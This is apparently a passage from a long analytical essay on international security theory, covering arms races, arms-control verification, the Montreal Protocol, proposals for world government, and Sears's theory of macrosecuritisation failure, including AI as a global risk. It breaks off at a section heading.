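This balance affects arms races because it determines how much a state must spend to offset a rival's forces. Suppose 50 cents of defence offsets each dollar a rival spends on attacking forces. If the rival spends $8 billion more, the state can restore its safety with $4 billion. The rival needs only $2 billion to answer that, and the race dies out. If it takes $1.50 to offset each dollar, the state must answer the same $8 billion with $12 billion, and the rival must then spend $18 billion. The balance also affects crises, because a state that would do much better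 by striking first has a reason to attack even if it would have preferred peace.

The second variable is whether the weapons that protect a state can also be used to attack. If they can't, a peaceful government can arm itself without frightening its neighbours, and an aggressive one reveals its intentions when it buys offensive weapons. Together the two variables produce four cases.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
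|---|---|---|
| Offence and defence look the same | Doubly dangerous: arms races are likely and crises reward the side that strikes first | The security dilemma is milder, and peaceful states can often all be fairly secure |
| Offence and defence look different | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; peaceful states get some warning | Doubly stable |

Jervis thinks that most periods of history come closest to the top-right case, because attacking is usually harder than defending but armies can do both. Europe before 1914 resembled the top-left case, because its leaders believed that the next war would be short and that whoever moved first would win. In fact, trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis suggests that if the leaders had understood the weapons they already had, Europe would have been in the doubly stable case. This makes the theory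 less useful for prediction, because governments act on what they believe about a technology, and they may be guessing when it is new.

In the table, Jervis counts mutual nuclear deterrence as the equivalent of a strong defence, which reverses the usual labels. Missiles aimed at cities count as defensive, because a state could credibly threaten to fire them only in reply to an attack on itself or its closest allies. A system that protected cities would count as offensive, because a state that had one could attack without fearing retaliation.

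Missile submarines are almost purely defensive. Finding and sinking the other side's submarines takes different equipment, so each side can build as many missile submarines as it likes without the other having to respond.

Agreements can also change which case rivals are in. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States promised not to fortify its Pacific islands. Japan could defend its home waters but could not defeat the American navy far from them. The lack of fortified bases made it harder for the United States to attack Japan. The arrangement broke down in the 1930s, when Japan wanted more than security.

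### Arms control between enemies

In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, limits its violence if it comes, or reduces the cost of preparing for it. On this definition, arms control need not mean fewer weapons. Two nuclear rivals that replaced vulnerable bombers with well-protected missiles could both become safer even if they ended up with more warheads, because neither would need to fire early for fear of losing its forces.

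Arms control does not always need a treaty. A state can reduce its rival's fear by buying weapons that are useless for surprise attack, and the rival may do the same.

Governments have rarely pursued stability alone in arms control. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes stability from disarmament and gaining an advantage, and shows that the Nixon administration pursued all three when it negotiated the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) argues that the superpowers also used arms control to protect their joint dominance against challenges that might upset it and lead to war. A treaty therefore shows that its signatories found it useful, though perhaps for reasons other than preventing a catastrophe.

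The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control would fail because the states that need it most are those that might fight each other, and their hostility keeps them from agreeing to anything important. Wolfsthal (2020) replies in *Why Arms Control?* that verified agreements between Washington and Moscow arguably stopped the arms race from getting worse. Gray overstates his case if he means that enemies never accept real limits, since the interwar naval powers accepted them. But he is right that a treaty gives little protection against a government that has decided to fight.

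### A shared picture of the danger

Rivals also have to agree on what the danger is. In 1992 the political scientist Peter Haas described how "epistemic communities" could help them do so. These are networks of specialists who share beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence and a policy aim. When governments do not understand a technical problem, they turn to such specialists for advice. If members of the same network advise both sides, rival governments may start to work out their interests from the same facts.

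Emanuel Adler traced the idea of nuclear arms control to American strategists, many of them at RAND, Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who developed it in the late 1950s and took it into the Kennedy administration. They also discussed it with Soviet scientists at private meetings such as the Pugwash conferences. The Soviet leadership was slow to accept it, and in 1967 Premier Alexei Kosygin was indignant when the Americans suggested that missile defences were dangerous. Oye notes that American negotiators later used the arms talks to try to teach their Soviet counterparts the logic of mutual assured destruction.

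Experts can change how governments rank the outcomes of these games. A government that regards missile defence as protection expects to gain by cheating on a ban. If it comes to believe that its rival would build more missiles in reply, it expects to gain much less, and the prisoner's dilemma may turn into a stag hunt.

Proving that experts caused an agreement is difficult because governments choose whom to listen to and may choose advisers who support what they already want. By Cameron's account, the superpowers also had other motives, so the influence of Adler's experts explains less of the outcome. The experts probably mattered most in giving both governments a common vocabulary, which would be a real contribution even if cost and politics decided the timing. Experts can do much less when they disagree about the danger.

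### What inspectors see

Rivals often can't agree on enough inspection to detect cheating, even when cooperation depends on detecting it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain that an inspector who checks that a military base contains no banned weapons may also learn how to attack the base. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) likewise asks how adversaries can prove that they are complying without making themselves easier to spy on.

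In Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement requires inspection that is thorough enough to deter cheating but does not reveal so much that the other side would rather use the information than keep the agreement. Suppose a government gains 30 units by cheating successfully and loses 20 if inspectors catch it. It will be tempted to cheat unless they have at least a 60 per cent chance of catching it, since 0.6 × 20 = 0.4 × 30. Suppose also that any inspection with more than a 50 per cent chance of catching it would reveal enough about its defences to make an attack worthwhile. No level of inspection then meets both requirements, so the two sides keep arming. If better procedures raised the 50 per cent limit to 75 per cent, any level between 60 and 75 per cent would work.

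In the model, distrust alone would not prevent arms control. If inspection revealed nothing except cheating, rivals could always reach an agreement by inspecting thoroughly enough, however great the temptation to cheat.

Iraq in the 1990s is their clearest case. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Saddam Hussein had given up nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Spying could not provide it. Iraq had concealed most of its biological programme for years, and outsiders discovered it only because Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family dispute. So the inspectors needed access to almost everything, including the presidential palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and the Special Security Office, which was responsible for hiding it.

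But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office was responsible for his security. The United States was helping his opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Recordings of Saddam's meetings show officials discussing whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites connected to his security. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons, but it had suspended its programmes by 1996. This misunderstanding contributed to the invasion of 2003.

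Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off the war would have been avoided. Their evidence doesn't establish this, since a government already trying to overthrow Saddam might have found another reason to invade. They are more convincing on why Iraq refused inspections that could have cleared it.

They find the same pattern between the world wars. Large warships took years to build in open shipyards, so spies could count them and the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Limits on aircraft would have needed inspectors, because a factory that made civil aircraft could quickly switch to bombers. Britain refused inspections, partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks were, and France might then have doubted Britain's promise to protect it from Germany.

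Weapons are easiest to limit when they are large, slow to make and unlike anything civilian. Inspections also give away less in an open society, where rivals already know much of what an inspector would see. Satellites can reduce the need for inspectors. A neutral body could report only whether a state was complying, if both sides trusted it and neither could plant spies in it. Inspections in Iraq went wrong because spies were planted in the inspecting body. Engineers can also design inspections to reveal less. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Americans devised a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles.

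### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol is the strongest example of states cooperating against a danger to the whole planet. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, rise into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks most of the ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and harms crops. In 1985 governments agreed to cooperate on the problem but set no limits. Two months later, British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

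In September 1987, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their production and use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused the ozone hole over Antarctica. As the evidence improved, governments tightened the treaty. In 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs completely, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol.

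The parties to the Montreal Protocol have phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances it controls. According to a United Nations scientific assessment published in January 2023, ozone should return to its 1980 level by around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. NASA scientists estimated in 2009 that if CFC use had kept growing, about two-thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065.

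Institutionalist theory explains much of this success. Expert panels gave every government the same regular assessment of the science, and the parties could tighten the limits without negotiating a new treaty each time. They also banned trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside, which made refusing to join more costly as membership grew. The Soviet Union joined after negotiators let it finish factories that were already in its five-year plan. China and India joined only after rich countries agreed in 1990 to create a fund to help poorer ones pay for the change. The fund has since received more than 4 billion dollars.

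Other conditions were more unusual. A few chemical companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and DuPont, which made about a quarter, supported international limits from 1986 and expected to sell the substitutes. The United States, the largest producer, did not face a prisoner's dilemma, because it had good reason to limit CFCs even if no other country did. A government estimate at the time put the cost to Americans of acting alone at about 21 billion dollars and the benefit at well over a trillion, mostly from preventing deaths from skin cancer.

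Cheating was also fairly easy to detect without visiting military bases or learning another country's secrets, because CFCs mix into the atmosphere and scientists can measure them from a distance. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and a study the next year traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions had fallen sharply by 2019.

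Agreements on other dangers could copy the Montreal Protocol's payments, trade penalties and regular scientific reviews. Its greatest advantage, that CFCs had almost no military value, is harder to reproduce. A country that gave them up had to buy different refrigerators, but it did not have to worry that a rival would gain a military advantage by keeping a secret stock.

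## The case for replacing the system of separate states

Scientists caught a breach of the Montreal Protocol by sampling the air. They cannot find a hidden nuclear warhead that way, and a few hidden warheads could decide a war. Nuclear one-worldists, the revolutionists in Deudney's classification, therefore doubt that agreements between independent states will ever be enough. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

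1. Under anarchy, major war recurs.
2. A major war can now end civilisation.
3. If civilisation is to last, anarchy must therefore end, or states must accept deep restrictions on what they can do under it.

The first premise doesn't require major wars to be frequent, so the absence of a world war since 1945 doesn't refute it. Campbell Craig points out in *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) that the superpowers came close to nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, although the dispute was relatively small and did not affect the basic security of either. Deterrence would have to prevent war in every such crisis for as long as rival states have nuclear weapons.

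Some scholars think the danger of nuclear war could disappear without new institutions if people came to find such a war as unacceptable as slavery. Craig replies in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* (2019) that people would remain free to change their minds again. He is right, but people living under a world government could also change their minds.

For the second premise, Deudney relies partly on Cold War research on the atmosphere. In the 1970s scientists found that a large nuclear war would probably destroy much of the ozone layer. In the 1980s they calculated that soot from burning cities would block sunlight, chill the interiors of the continents for several years and devastate food production. An attacker would then suffer terribly even if its victim never fired back.

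The conclusion also depends on the assumption that only a new political order can make the risk small enough, which the premises don't establish. Reformers can accept both premises and still trust deterrence and arms control.

### Realists who wanted a world state

In the first years after Hiroshima, most one-worldists, including Albert Einstein, wanted a world state quickly because they expected a nuclear war without one. Deudney describes several competing plans. A committee in Chicago drafted a constitution for a liberal democratic federation with the full powers of a state. More cautious federalists wanted a world state that would hold all the nuclear weapons and do nothing else. James Burnham, an American political writer, proposed that the United States use its early nuclear monopoly to destroy the Soviet Union and then form a world government.

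The campaign faded after the failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. But around 1960 two leading American realists, Hans Morgenthau and the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr, concluded that a world state was logically necessary, though both had earlier rejected the idea.

In 1947 Morgenthau warned that a world state could become a "totalitarian monster". By 1960, after the arrival of hydrogen bombs and intercontinental missiles, he thought that having no world state was worse. As Craig reconstructs his reasoning, no state will disarm completely unless it is sure that its rivals have done the same. Only an authority that can inspect every country and enforce disarmament could provide that assurance, and such an authority would be a world government.

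Morgenthau also thought that the superpowers would refuse to create a world state. They would have to make it more powerful than either of them while they were still competing for power, so he thought they had to settle that competition before they could disarm. The only shortcuts he saw were for the United States to disarm alone or to conquer the Soviet Union. He rejected both and recommended negotiation and arms control in the meantime, and Niebuhr had no better answer.

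In the late 1950s John Herz, who had named the security dilemma, argued that people had given their loyalty to territorial states because these could protect them behind a "hard shell" of defended borders, which bombers and missiles could now pass over. Herz did not expect a world state soon. He wanted governments to stabilise the nuclear standoff first, and then to start treating the survival of humanity as a shared interest. In 1968 he conceded that territorial states would last longer than he had thought. This is a problem for advocates of a world state, because people had stayed loyal to states that could no longer protect them from nuclear attack.

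### More dangers than nuclear war

*International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats* (Sears, 2021) extends the argument to all human-made existential threats. Sears calls these threats a material revolution because they change the physical conditions in which states seek security. His framework resembles Marx's account of how new means of production undermine an old social order. He argues that the "forces of destruction" available in a period determine which "modes of protection" can work.

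Armies and the balance of power could protect a country when the main danger was an invader, but they cannot keep out a nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic. Sears therefore sees a growing contradiction between what technology can now do and a system in which separate states provide for their own security, often by force. He concludes that security should mean the survival of humanity.

Sears explains well why the old methods fail, but it doesn't follow that better ones will replace them. In earlier centuries, a state that relied on obsolete defences could lose to one that had adapted, and the winner then spread its methods. A catastrophe that destroyed every state at once would leave no successful example to copy.

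Bostrom considers dangers that might come from individuals as well as states. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. The balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). Nobody knows whether the urn also contains a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

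Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing what nearly everyone opposes, the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation if they could. Bostrom counts the death of 15 per cent of the world's population as devastation, a lower threshold than Sears's.

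His best-known example is "easy nukes". Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories, but physics might have allowed anyone to make one at home. If one adult in a million were willing to use such a weapon, more than 5,000 people would have to be stopped. A world state that disarmed governments would not be enough, because somebody would also have to watch individuals. In another example, powerful states can destroy their rivals by striking first and have strong reasons to do so. Preventing that would depend more on effective global governance than on policing.

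In Bostrom's example of very thorough policing, everyone would wear a device with cameras and microphones, and officials would step in when it detected signs of a forbidden weapon. He does not claim that his vulnerable world hypothesis is true or that governments should build this system now. But the surveillance would need to be in place before anyone made the dangerous discovery, so people would certainly lose their privacy in return for protection from an invention that might never come, or that defences such as vaccines might contain. The hypothesis is a good reason to look for dangerous technologies early, but a much weaker reason to build the surveillance system in advance.

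### A monopoly of force or mutual restraint

Craig thinks the realists of 1960 were right. He wants a world state to take every nuclear weapon from existing states and be powerful enough to stop anyone from building more. He calls this a Weberian state, after the sociologist Max Weber, who defined the state by its monopoly of legitimate force. A world government without this monopoly could not make a nuclear-armed member obey its laws. Craig expects a conflict with such a member to eventually lead to war or bring down the world government.

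Deudney objects that people need protection from governments as well as from wars, and that nobody outside a murderous world state could intervene to stop it. He draws his alternative from the republican tradition of restraining and dividing power, which shaped the American constitution. States would deepen arms control in stages until nobody had nuclear weapons ready for use. Ideally, no international body would have more than minimal armed force.

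Theorists often picture states as billiard balls, with hard shells that survive collisions. Deudney says nuclear weapons have made states as fragile as eggs. He thinks they need something like an egg carton to keep them apart, and he rejects merging them into one larger state.

Deudney would start with the material for bombs. All the weapons-usable uranium and plutonium in the world would roughly fill a high-school basketball gymnasium, and it emits detectable radiation. Governments would draw up a complete inventory, stop producing plutonium and shrink the stock. They would dismantle their weapons but keep the means to rebuild some at heavily defended sites. These sites would be alike in every country and open to monitoring by the others. A leader who wanted to use a nuclear weapon would first have to get it built, and several authorities would have to consent. Officials who broke the rules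 could face criminal trial. Deudney even suggests that the people who make these decisions might sit as close as is minimally safe to an occasional nuclear explosion, so that they remember what they are dealing with.

He would also let members withdraw. This makes the union easier to join, but it also keeps rearmament possible. Suppose two rivals each need 90 days to rebuild a weapon, and one secretly finds a way to do it in 60. It could then have a monopoly for a month. Monitoring the official sites would not reveal a secret site, which is why Craig thinks only a state with real power over its members could prevent this.

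### Who would be in charge

Craig also objects that only the United States could set up and police the order Deudney wants. In a 2012 paper with John Ikenberry, Deudney called for the United States to promote liberal democracy around the world. Craig argues that Russia and China would see the new order as a Pax Americana, an American empire in all but name, and would refuse to join, as Stalin refused the Baruch Plan. The members would then keep their own weapons in case of war with the states outside, and the world would be much as it is today.

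Craig sees two possible solutions. The liberal states could wait for Russia and China to become liberal, which may never happen. Or the United States could build a nuclear force capable of disarming its rivals and use it to make them join. That would carry a tremendous risk of causing the war that everyone was trying to prevent.

This is a serious problem for the 2012 paper, but less so for Deudney's later proposals, which would take ready nuclear weapons away from the United States too. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, also reports Deudney's view that states are far more likely to accept verified mutual reductions than to create a central body with decisive military power.

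Deudney seems to be right on that point, because Craig's plan has the same difficulty in a worse form. Somebody would have to command the world's only nuclear arsenal, and Washington and Beijing would each want to know who. Craig says the great powers must compromise before a nuclear war, since afterwards it would be too late for the few survivors to do so. But he gives little reason to think the powers will compromise, and most of his historical evidence shows why they didn't in the past.

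### Whether a world state is coming anyway

In *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, Alexander Wendt (2003) argues that a world state will emerge whatever governments now intend. If he is right, it matters less that no government wants to start creating one. Wendt is a leading constructivist, meaning that he explains world politics largely by the ideas and identities that people create together. He thinks two forces push towards a world state: rivalry under anarchy, which makes weapons and wars more destructive, and the struggle of individuals and groups for recognition, meaning acceptance by others as equals with rights of their own.

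*The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (Jebari and Adler, 2025) summarises how the second force is supposed to work. A group that others treat as inferior will resist, and suppressing it takes effort and resources. The dominant group is also unsatisfied, because respect from people it despises means little to it, so only mutual recognition is stable. As states come to recognise one another, they fight for more limited aims and then cooperate against any state that still threatens the rest. But a powerful state can withdraw its recognition at any time. People who want a secure right to recognition therefore need someone to enforce it, and Wendt thinks only a world state can do that. Such a state could still leave local cultures and politics alone.

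In *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, Shannon (2005) objects that very little in human affairs is inevitable. If people make the political world through their ideas, they can also make one without a world state. Nationalists may want recognition from foreigners and still refuse to share a government with them. Wendt allows for setbacks, but the more setbacks his theory allows, the harder it is to say what evidence would count against it.

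Timing is a bigger problem. Wendt guesses that a world state will form within about 200 years. If the risk of a civilisation-ending war were 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one for 200 years would be about 13 per cent. Wendt expects wars along the way to push people towards a world state, but a nuclear war might leave no survivors to learn from it.

Jebari and Adler, writing for the Institute for Futures Studies in Sweden, try to avoid depending on any one theory. They ask whether humanity is passing through a "time of perils", a few centuries of high extinction risk followed by lasting safety. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this century at one in six. If that risk stayed the same each century, the chance over a thousand years would be about 84 per cent.

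They propose that a "world system of governance" would reduce the risk. This could be anything from a world state to a close union of sovereign states, as long as it makes war between states much less likely, settles disputes through an authority that members accept, and makes cooperation much easier. They find a route to such a system in three schools of international relations. Some realists expect it because nuclear weapons make anarchy too dangerous, constructivists such as Wendt expect it to emerge from the struggle for recognition, and liberals expect it to emerge from trade, international institutions and the spread of democracy.

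The agreement between schools is less impressive than it looks, because Deudney and Burnham are unusual among realists and most constructivists don't share Wendt's confidence. The schools also disagree about what drives politics, so they cannot all be right about why the system will emerge. Jebari and Adler define the system partly by its success in reducing war, so it is easy to show that it would make people safer but harder to show that it will arise.

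Those who argue that replacing the system of separate states will take centuries rather than millennia point to the growth of international institutions and of world trade, which rose from about 25 per cent of global output in 1972 to 63 per cent in 2022. But most of that rise came before 2008, and heavy trade with Europe did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine in 2022.

Jebari and Adler have a better answer to the philosopher David Thorstad, who doubts that world unity would reduce the risk very much. Thorstad reasons that a world government would have only about 20 times as strong an incentive to prevent extinction as an American government that counted only American lives. Jebari and Adler reply that the main benefit would come from ending the rivalry that leads states to build dangerous weapons and neglect safety. This holds for AI as well as for nuclear and biological weapons, but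 only if the system is strong enough to stop the rivalry. They consider a union like the European Union strong enough, though the EU could not keep Britain, then a member, out of the Iraq war.

### Tyranny, civil war and the way there

Immanuel Kant wanted permanent peace but did not advocate a world state because he feared it would become a tyranny. Foreign powers can sometimes remove a tyrant, and people can flee to a freer country, but neither would be possible under a world tyranny. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* offers two replies. Kant lived before war could kill everyone, so he had less to fear from leaving states independent. And a world government would have no foreign enemies, which rulers often use to justify conscription, heavy taxes and the suppression of dissent.

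The second reply is only partly convincing, because rulers also use enemies at home. A world state that feared a hidden bomb would always have an excuse to search people's houses, and Bostrom's kind of policing would give it the means. People who think that a permanent tyranny would itself destroy humanity's potential may therefore fear a world state almost as much as extinction. Craig accepts the danger of tyranny, but he believes that no weaker government can prevent nuclear war, so he thinks scholars should work on preventing tyranny.

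A world state could also break apart. Waltz warned in 1979 that the prospect of a world government would give people reason to prepare for a world civil war. Some of the bloodiest wars of the nineteenth century were fought within states, including the Taiping Rebellion in China, which killed perhaps 20 million people. Under Craig's plan, rebels would start without nuclear weapons but might capture part of the arsenal. Deudney's plan would leave no arsenal to capture, but members might race to rebuild their own. Either war could start less destructively than a nuclear war today, but the danger of nuclear war would remain.

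The transition itself could also be dangerous. Craig admits that the existing order owes some of its stability to nuclear weapons, so an attempt to remove them could set off the war it was supposed to prevent. If the present system carries a 0.5 per cent risk of a civilisation-ending war each year, the risk over a century is about 39 per cent. A transition with a single 20 per cent risk, followed by a yearly risk of 0.05 per cent, would lower the total to about 24 per cent. But if the present risk is only 0.1 per cent a year, the risk over a century is less than 10 per cent, and the same transition would increase it. Nobody knows the real figures. Much of the disagreement between reformers and revolutionists is about how dangerous deterrence is, and a reformer who came to think it much more dangerous would have good reason to change sides.

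Someone would also have to go first. Deudney's best example is Mikhail Gorbachev, who as Soviet leader in the 1980s called for the complete elimination of nuclear weapons and a much stronger United Nations. Deudney thinks one-worldist ideas guided the arms treaties that Gorbachev negotiated with Ronald Reagan. Some historians give more weight to the Soviet economy, and neither country gave up its nuclear weapons. Still, the leader of a superpower took these ideas seriously, which Morgenthau had little reason to expect. Deudney adds that countries without nuclear weapons could adopt parts of his plan now, including its educational measures, and then press the nuclear states to join them. They could not disarm the nuclear states that way.

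### Common security without a world state

Lewis-Jones agrees with Craig and Deudney that nuclear weapons endanger humanity, but asks why governments that know this have not acted on it. He argues that states seek a stable sense of who they are, which scholars call ontological security, and sometimes put it before physical safety. The United States came to define itself partly by its opposition to the Soviet Union. Nuclear deterrence became a routine that confirmed this identity, so giving it up would feel like a threat even if it made Americans safer.

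This may explain some of the attachment to nuclear weapons, but Lewis-Jones goes too far when he says that states that rely on deterrence cannot be acting to survive. A government may reasonably believe that disarming would expose it to conquest, and accept a small risk of nuclear war to avoid a larger risk of defeat. Even if it has misjudged those risks, it has not necessarily put its identity ahead of its survival.

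Lewis-Jones wants the great powers to restore their relations and build "common security", in which states seek security with their adversaries rather than against them. The idea goes back to a 1982 international commission led by the Swedish politician Olof Palme. Lewis-Jones would replace the American-led order with one that recognises the great powers' equal rights to survival, security and sovereignty. They would keep their status, and he hopes better relations would open the way to nuclear abolition.

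To show the urgency, he cites a war game in which American researchers played out a conflict between the United States and China over Taiwan 15 times. Three of the games ended in a large-scale nuclear exchange with hundreds of millions of casualties. The games began with the war already under way, so they are not evidence of how likely such a war is, but they suggest that leaders could not count on keeping one limited.

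Common security avoids the worst dangers of a world state, since no state has to hand over its arsenal or obey a global government. Washington, Moscow and Beijing are also more likely to accept it. But the great powers would remain under anarchy, and a new leader could end the arrangement. Lewis-Jones does not say what settlement over Ukraine or Taiwan would satisfy all of them, and without one, his plan faces Morgenthau's problem that states will not disarm until they have settled their rivalry.

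## Whose survival is at stake: the nation or humanity

Morgenthau's problem arises only while each government fears its rival more than it fears the weapons. Nathan Sears tried to explain why great powers so often fear their rivals more, even when their own scientists warn them that a weapon could kill everyone. He built on securitisation theory, an account of how people come to treat something as a matter of survival.

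### How an issue becomes a matter of survival

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and their colleagues, known as the Copenhagen School, developed securitisation theory in the 1990s. In their account, somebody with authority, usually a government, declares that something threatens the survival of a thing people value, called the referent object, and asks for extraordinary measures that the normal rules of politics would not allow. The issue becomes securitised only if an audience accepts the claim.

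During the COVID-19 pandemic, many governments declared that the virus threatened their populations. Most people accepted this and put up with stay-at-home orders for months. Many other diseases kill people every year without any government trying to impose such orders.

Gideon Futerman, who later applied the theory to AI, compares two ways a country might kill its neighbour's citizens. If smoke from its coal plant kills ten of them a year, nobody expects the neighbour to bomb the plant. If it fires a missile that kills five, bombing the launch site becomes a real possibility. The comparison shows that the number of deaths does not determine what counts as a security issue, though it is slightly unfair because a missile also shows hostile intent and more may follow.

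Scholars use securitisation theory to study why some dangers get emergency treatment and others don't, without implying that the threats are imaginary. Many of them distrust emergency treatment. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) warns that securitisation can lead to excessive responses outside the control of the law and ordinary politics. Copenhagen writers also use "existential threat" much more broadly than Sears does, to mean a danger to the survival of any referent object, including a single state.

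### Protecting something larger than a state

In 2009 Buzan and Wæver introduced the term macrosecuritisation for cases in which the referent object, the thing to be protected, is larger than a state, such as the free world, socialism, Islam or humanity. During the Cold War, leaders on both sides claimed to be defending a way of life shared by many countries, and this took priority over smaller concerns. In 1953, for example, the Danish authorities forced Inughuit families in northern Greenland to leave their homes near Thule, where the United States had built an air base.

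Macrosecuritisation can therefore make humanity less safe, as it did in the Cold War, when two blocs prepared to destroy each other. Non-Western states practise it too. The book *Chinese Macrosecuritization* examines how China has positioned itself in global debates about the Cold War, nuclear weapons and the climate, including how its claims to speak for humanity or civilisation have affected its politics.

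Sears wanted governments to make humanity the referent object of security, meaning the thing to be protected. *Existential Security* contrasts this with two older approaches. National security protects the state, mainly through military force and the balance of power, and human security protects individuals. Existential security would protect humankind from dangers of its own making, through mutual restraint and greater resilience. States and global institutions would provide this protection, planning over generations.

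The choice of referent object, meaning whose survival a government puts first, can reverse a decision even if nobody disputes the facts. Suppose a government believes that racing to build superintelligence carries a 5 per cent risk of human extinction, while holding back carries a 20 per cent risk that a rival will dominate it. If it puts the state's survival and independence first, it races, because racing carries the lower risk of losing them. If it puts humanity's survival first, it holds back, because only extinction counts as failure.

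### Sears's theory of failure

Sears defended his doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto in October 2022 (Lecavalier and Stiles 2023) and died in a fire the following March. The memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* reproduces his abstract, in which he asks why states repeatedly fail to take extraordinary action for the survival of humankind.

He calls this macrosecuritisation failure. It occurs when someone with a reasonable claim to be heard describes an issue as an existential threat to humanity and offers a way to survive it, but states do not respond in a way "sufficient to reduce or neutralize the danger".

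No world authority can declare an emergency on behalf of humanity, so Sears thinks the great powers collectively decide whether an attempt to declare one succeeds. In a related paper, he proposed that a state counts as a great power only if it could destroy humanity. He compared eight leading states on nuclear war, climate change and AI, and found that the United States, Russia and China met this standard.

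These governments face two competing narratives. One is that a technology threatens humanity, so everyone should accept limits on it. The other is that a rival threatens the nation, so the nation needs the technology first. The narratives are hard to combine because they lead to opposite policies. For example, a scientist's wish to share information with the other side in order to limit a weapon is sensible under the first narrative but reckless under the second. Once officials adopt the national narrative, they give most weight to military advice, restrict what outsiders can know, and see their rival's similar behaviour as proof that they were right.

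Sears names three conditions that affect which narrative wins:

1. how stable the distribution of power between states is
2. which groups at home are trying to define the threat, and how much influence they have
3. what political leaders themselves believe about the danger.

When conditions favour the national narrative, states fear their rivals more than the existential threat. The three case studies are the control of atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the making of the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014.

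He also considered seven other cases more briefly. The table gives his verdict on whether the great powers agreed that each danger required extraordinary action, along with what governments did.

| Attempt to protect humanity from | Sears's verdict | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic weapons, through international control | Failure | Washington and Moscow could not agree in 1946, and both built arsenals |
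| The spread of nuclear weapons | Success | Most states promised in a 1968 treaty not to acquire them; the great powers kept theirs |
| Biological weapons | Success | They signed a ban in 1972, which the Soviet Union secretly broke |
| Nuclear winter | Success | Reagan and Gorbachev both spoke of the danger before agreeing arms cuts |
| The ozone hole | Success | They phased out CFCs under the Montreal Protocol |
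| Global warming | Failure | They signed a 1992 convention without binding limits on emissions |
| Nuclear weapons, through prohibition | Failure | No nuclear-armed state joined the 2017 ban |
| AI | Failure | They mostly treated AI as a source of national power |
| The climate emergency | Failure | Many parliaments declared an emergency, but world emissions kept rising |
| Biodiversity loss | Failure | They fully met none of their twenty global targets for 2020 |

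Some of these verdicts are open to dispute. Haydn Belfield, a researcher on existential risk who knew Sears, asks in *Nathan Sears* (2023) whether the biological weapons ban should count as a success, since the Soviet Union then built the largest biological weapons programme ever. He also suggests that Sears missed the limits on missile defences, a good example of cooperation. Futerman calls the four successes only partial. Uchaev and Kvartalnov conclude in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024) that no attempt to macrosecuritise nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded. That is hard to reconcile with Sears's verdicts on proliferation and nuclear winter.

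The list of failures is still valuable, because most research on securitisation has examined cases in which it worked, and researchers can't learn what makes it work from those cases alone.

### Whether the definition assumes the answer

Futerman argued that national narratives are by definition dangerous if they lead to macrosecuritisation failure. A reader objected that nobody can prove facts about the world by definition. Futerman conceded that he had put the point badly and that Sears's definition of failure is rather slippery, because it counts an attempt as a failure only if states have not dealt with the danger.

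The objection is partly correct, because macrosecuritisation failure is bad for humanity by definition. But Sears's main claim is that national narratives cause the failure, and that could be false. There would be evidence against it if great powers had often adopted national narratives and still dealt with the danger.

Another problem is that the definition combines whether governments accept that humanity is in danger with whether they do enough about it, and these questions can have different answers. In Sears's own judgment, the great powers accepted the danger of biological weapons and agreed on a ban, but one of them then made the danger worse. Governments can also do enough without accepting that humanity is in danger. American officials could justify limits on CFCs by counting the skin cancers the limits would prevent at home, without appealing to the survival of humanity. Futerman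 himself can imagine macrosecuritisation failing while governments still act effectively.

Researchers would do better to record the two answers separately. They also need to use what leaders said before deciding to establish which narrative prevailed. If they instead infer from a failed negotiation that the leaders must have been thinking of their own nation's survival, the theory cannot be proved wrong.

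### Does framing cause rivalry or reflect it?

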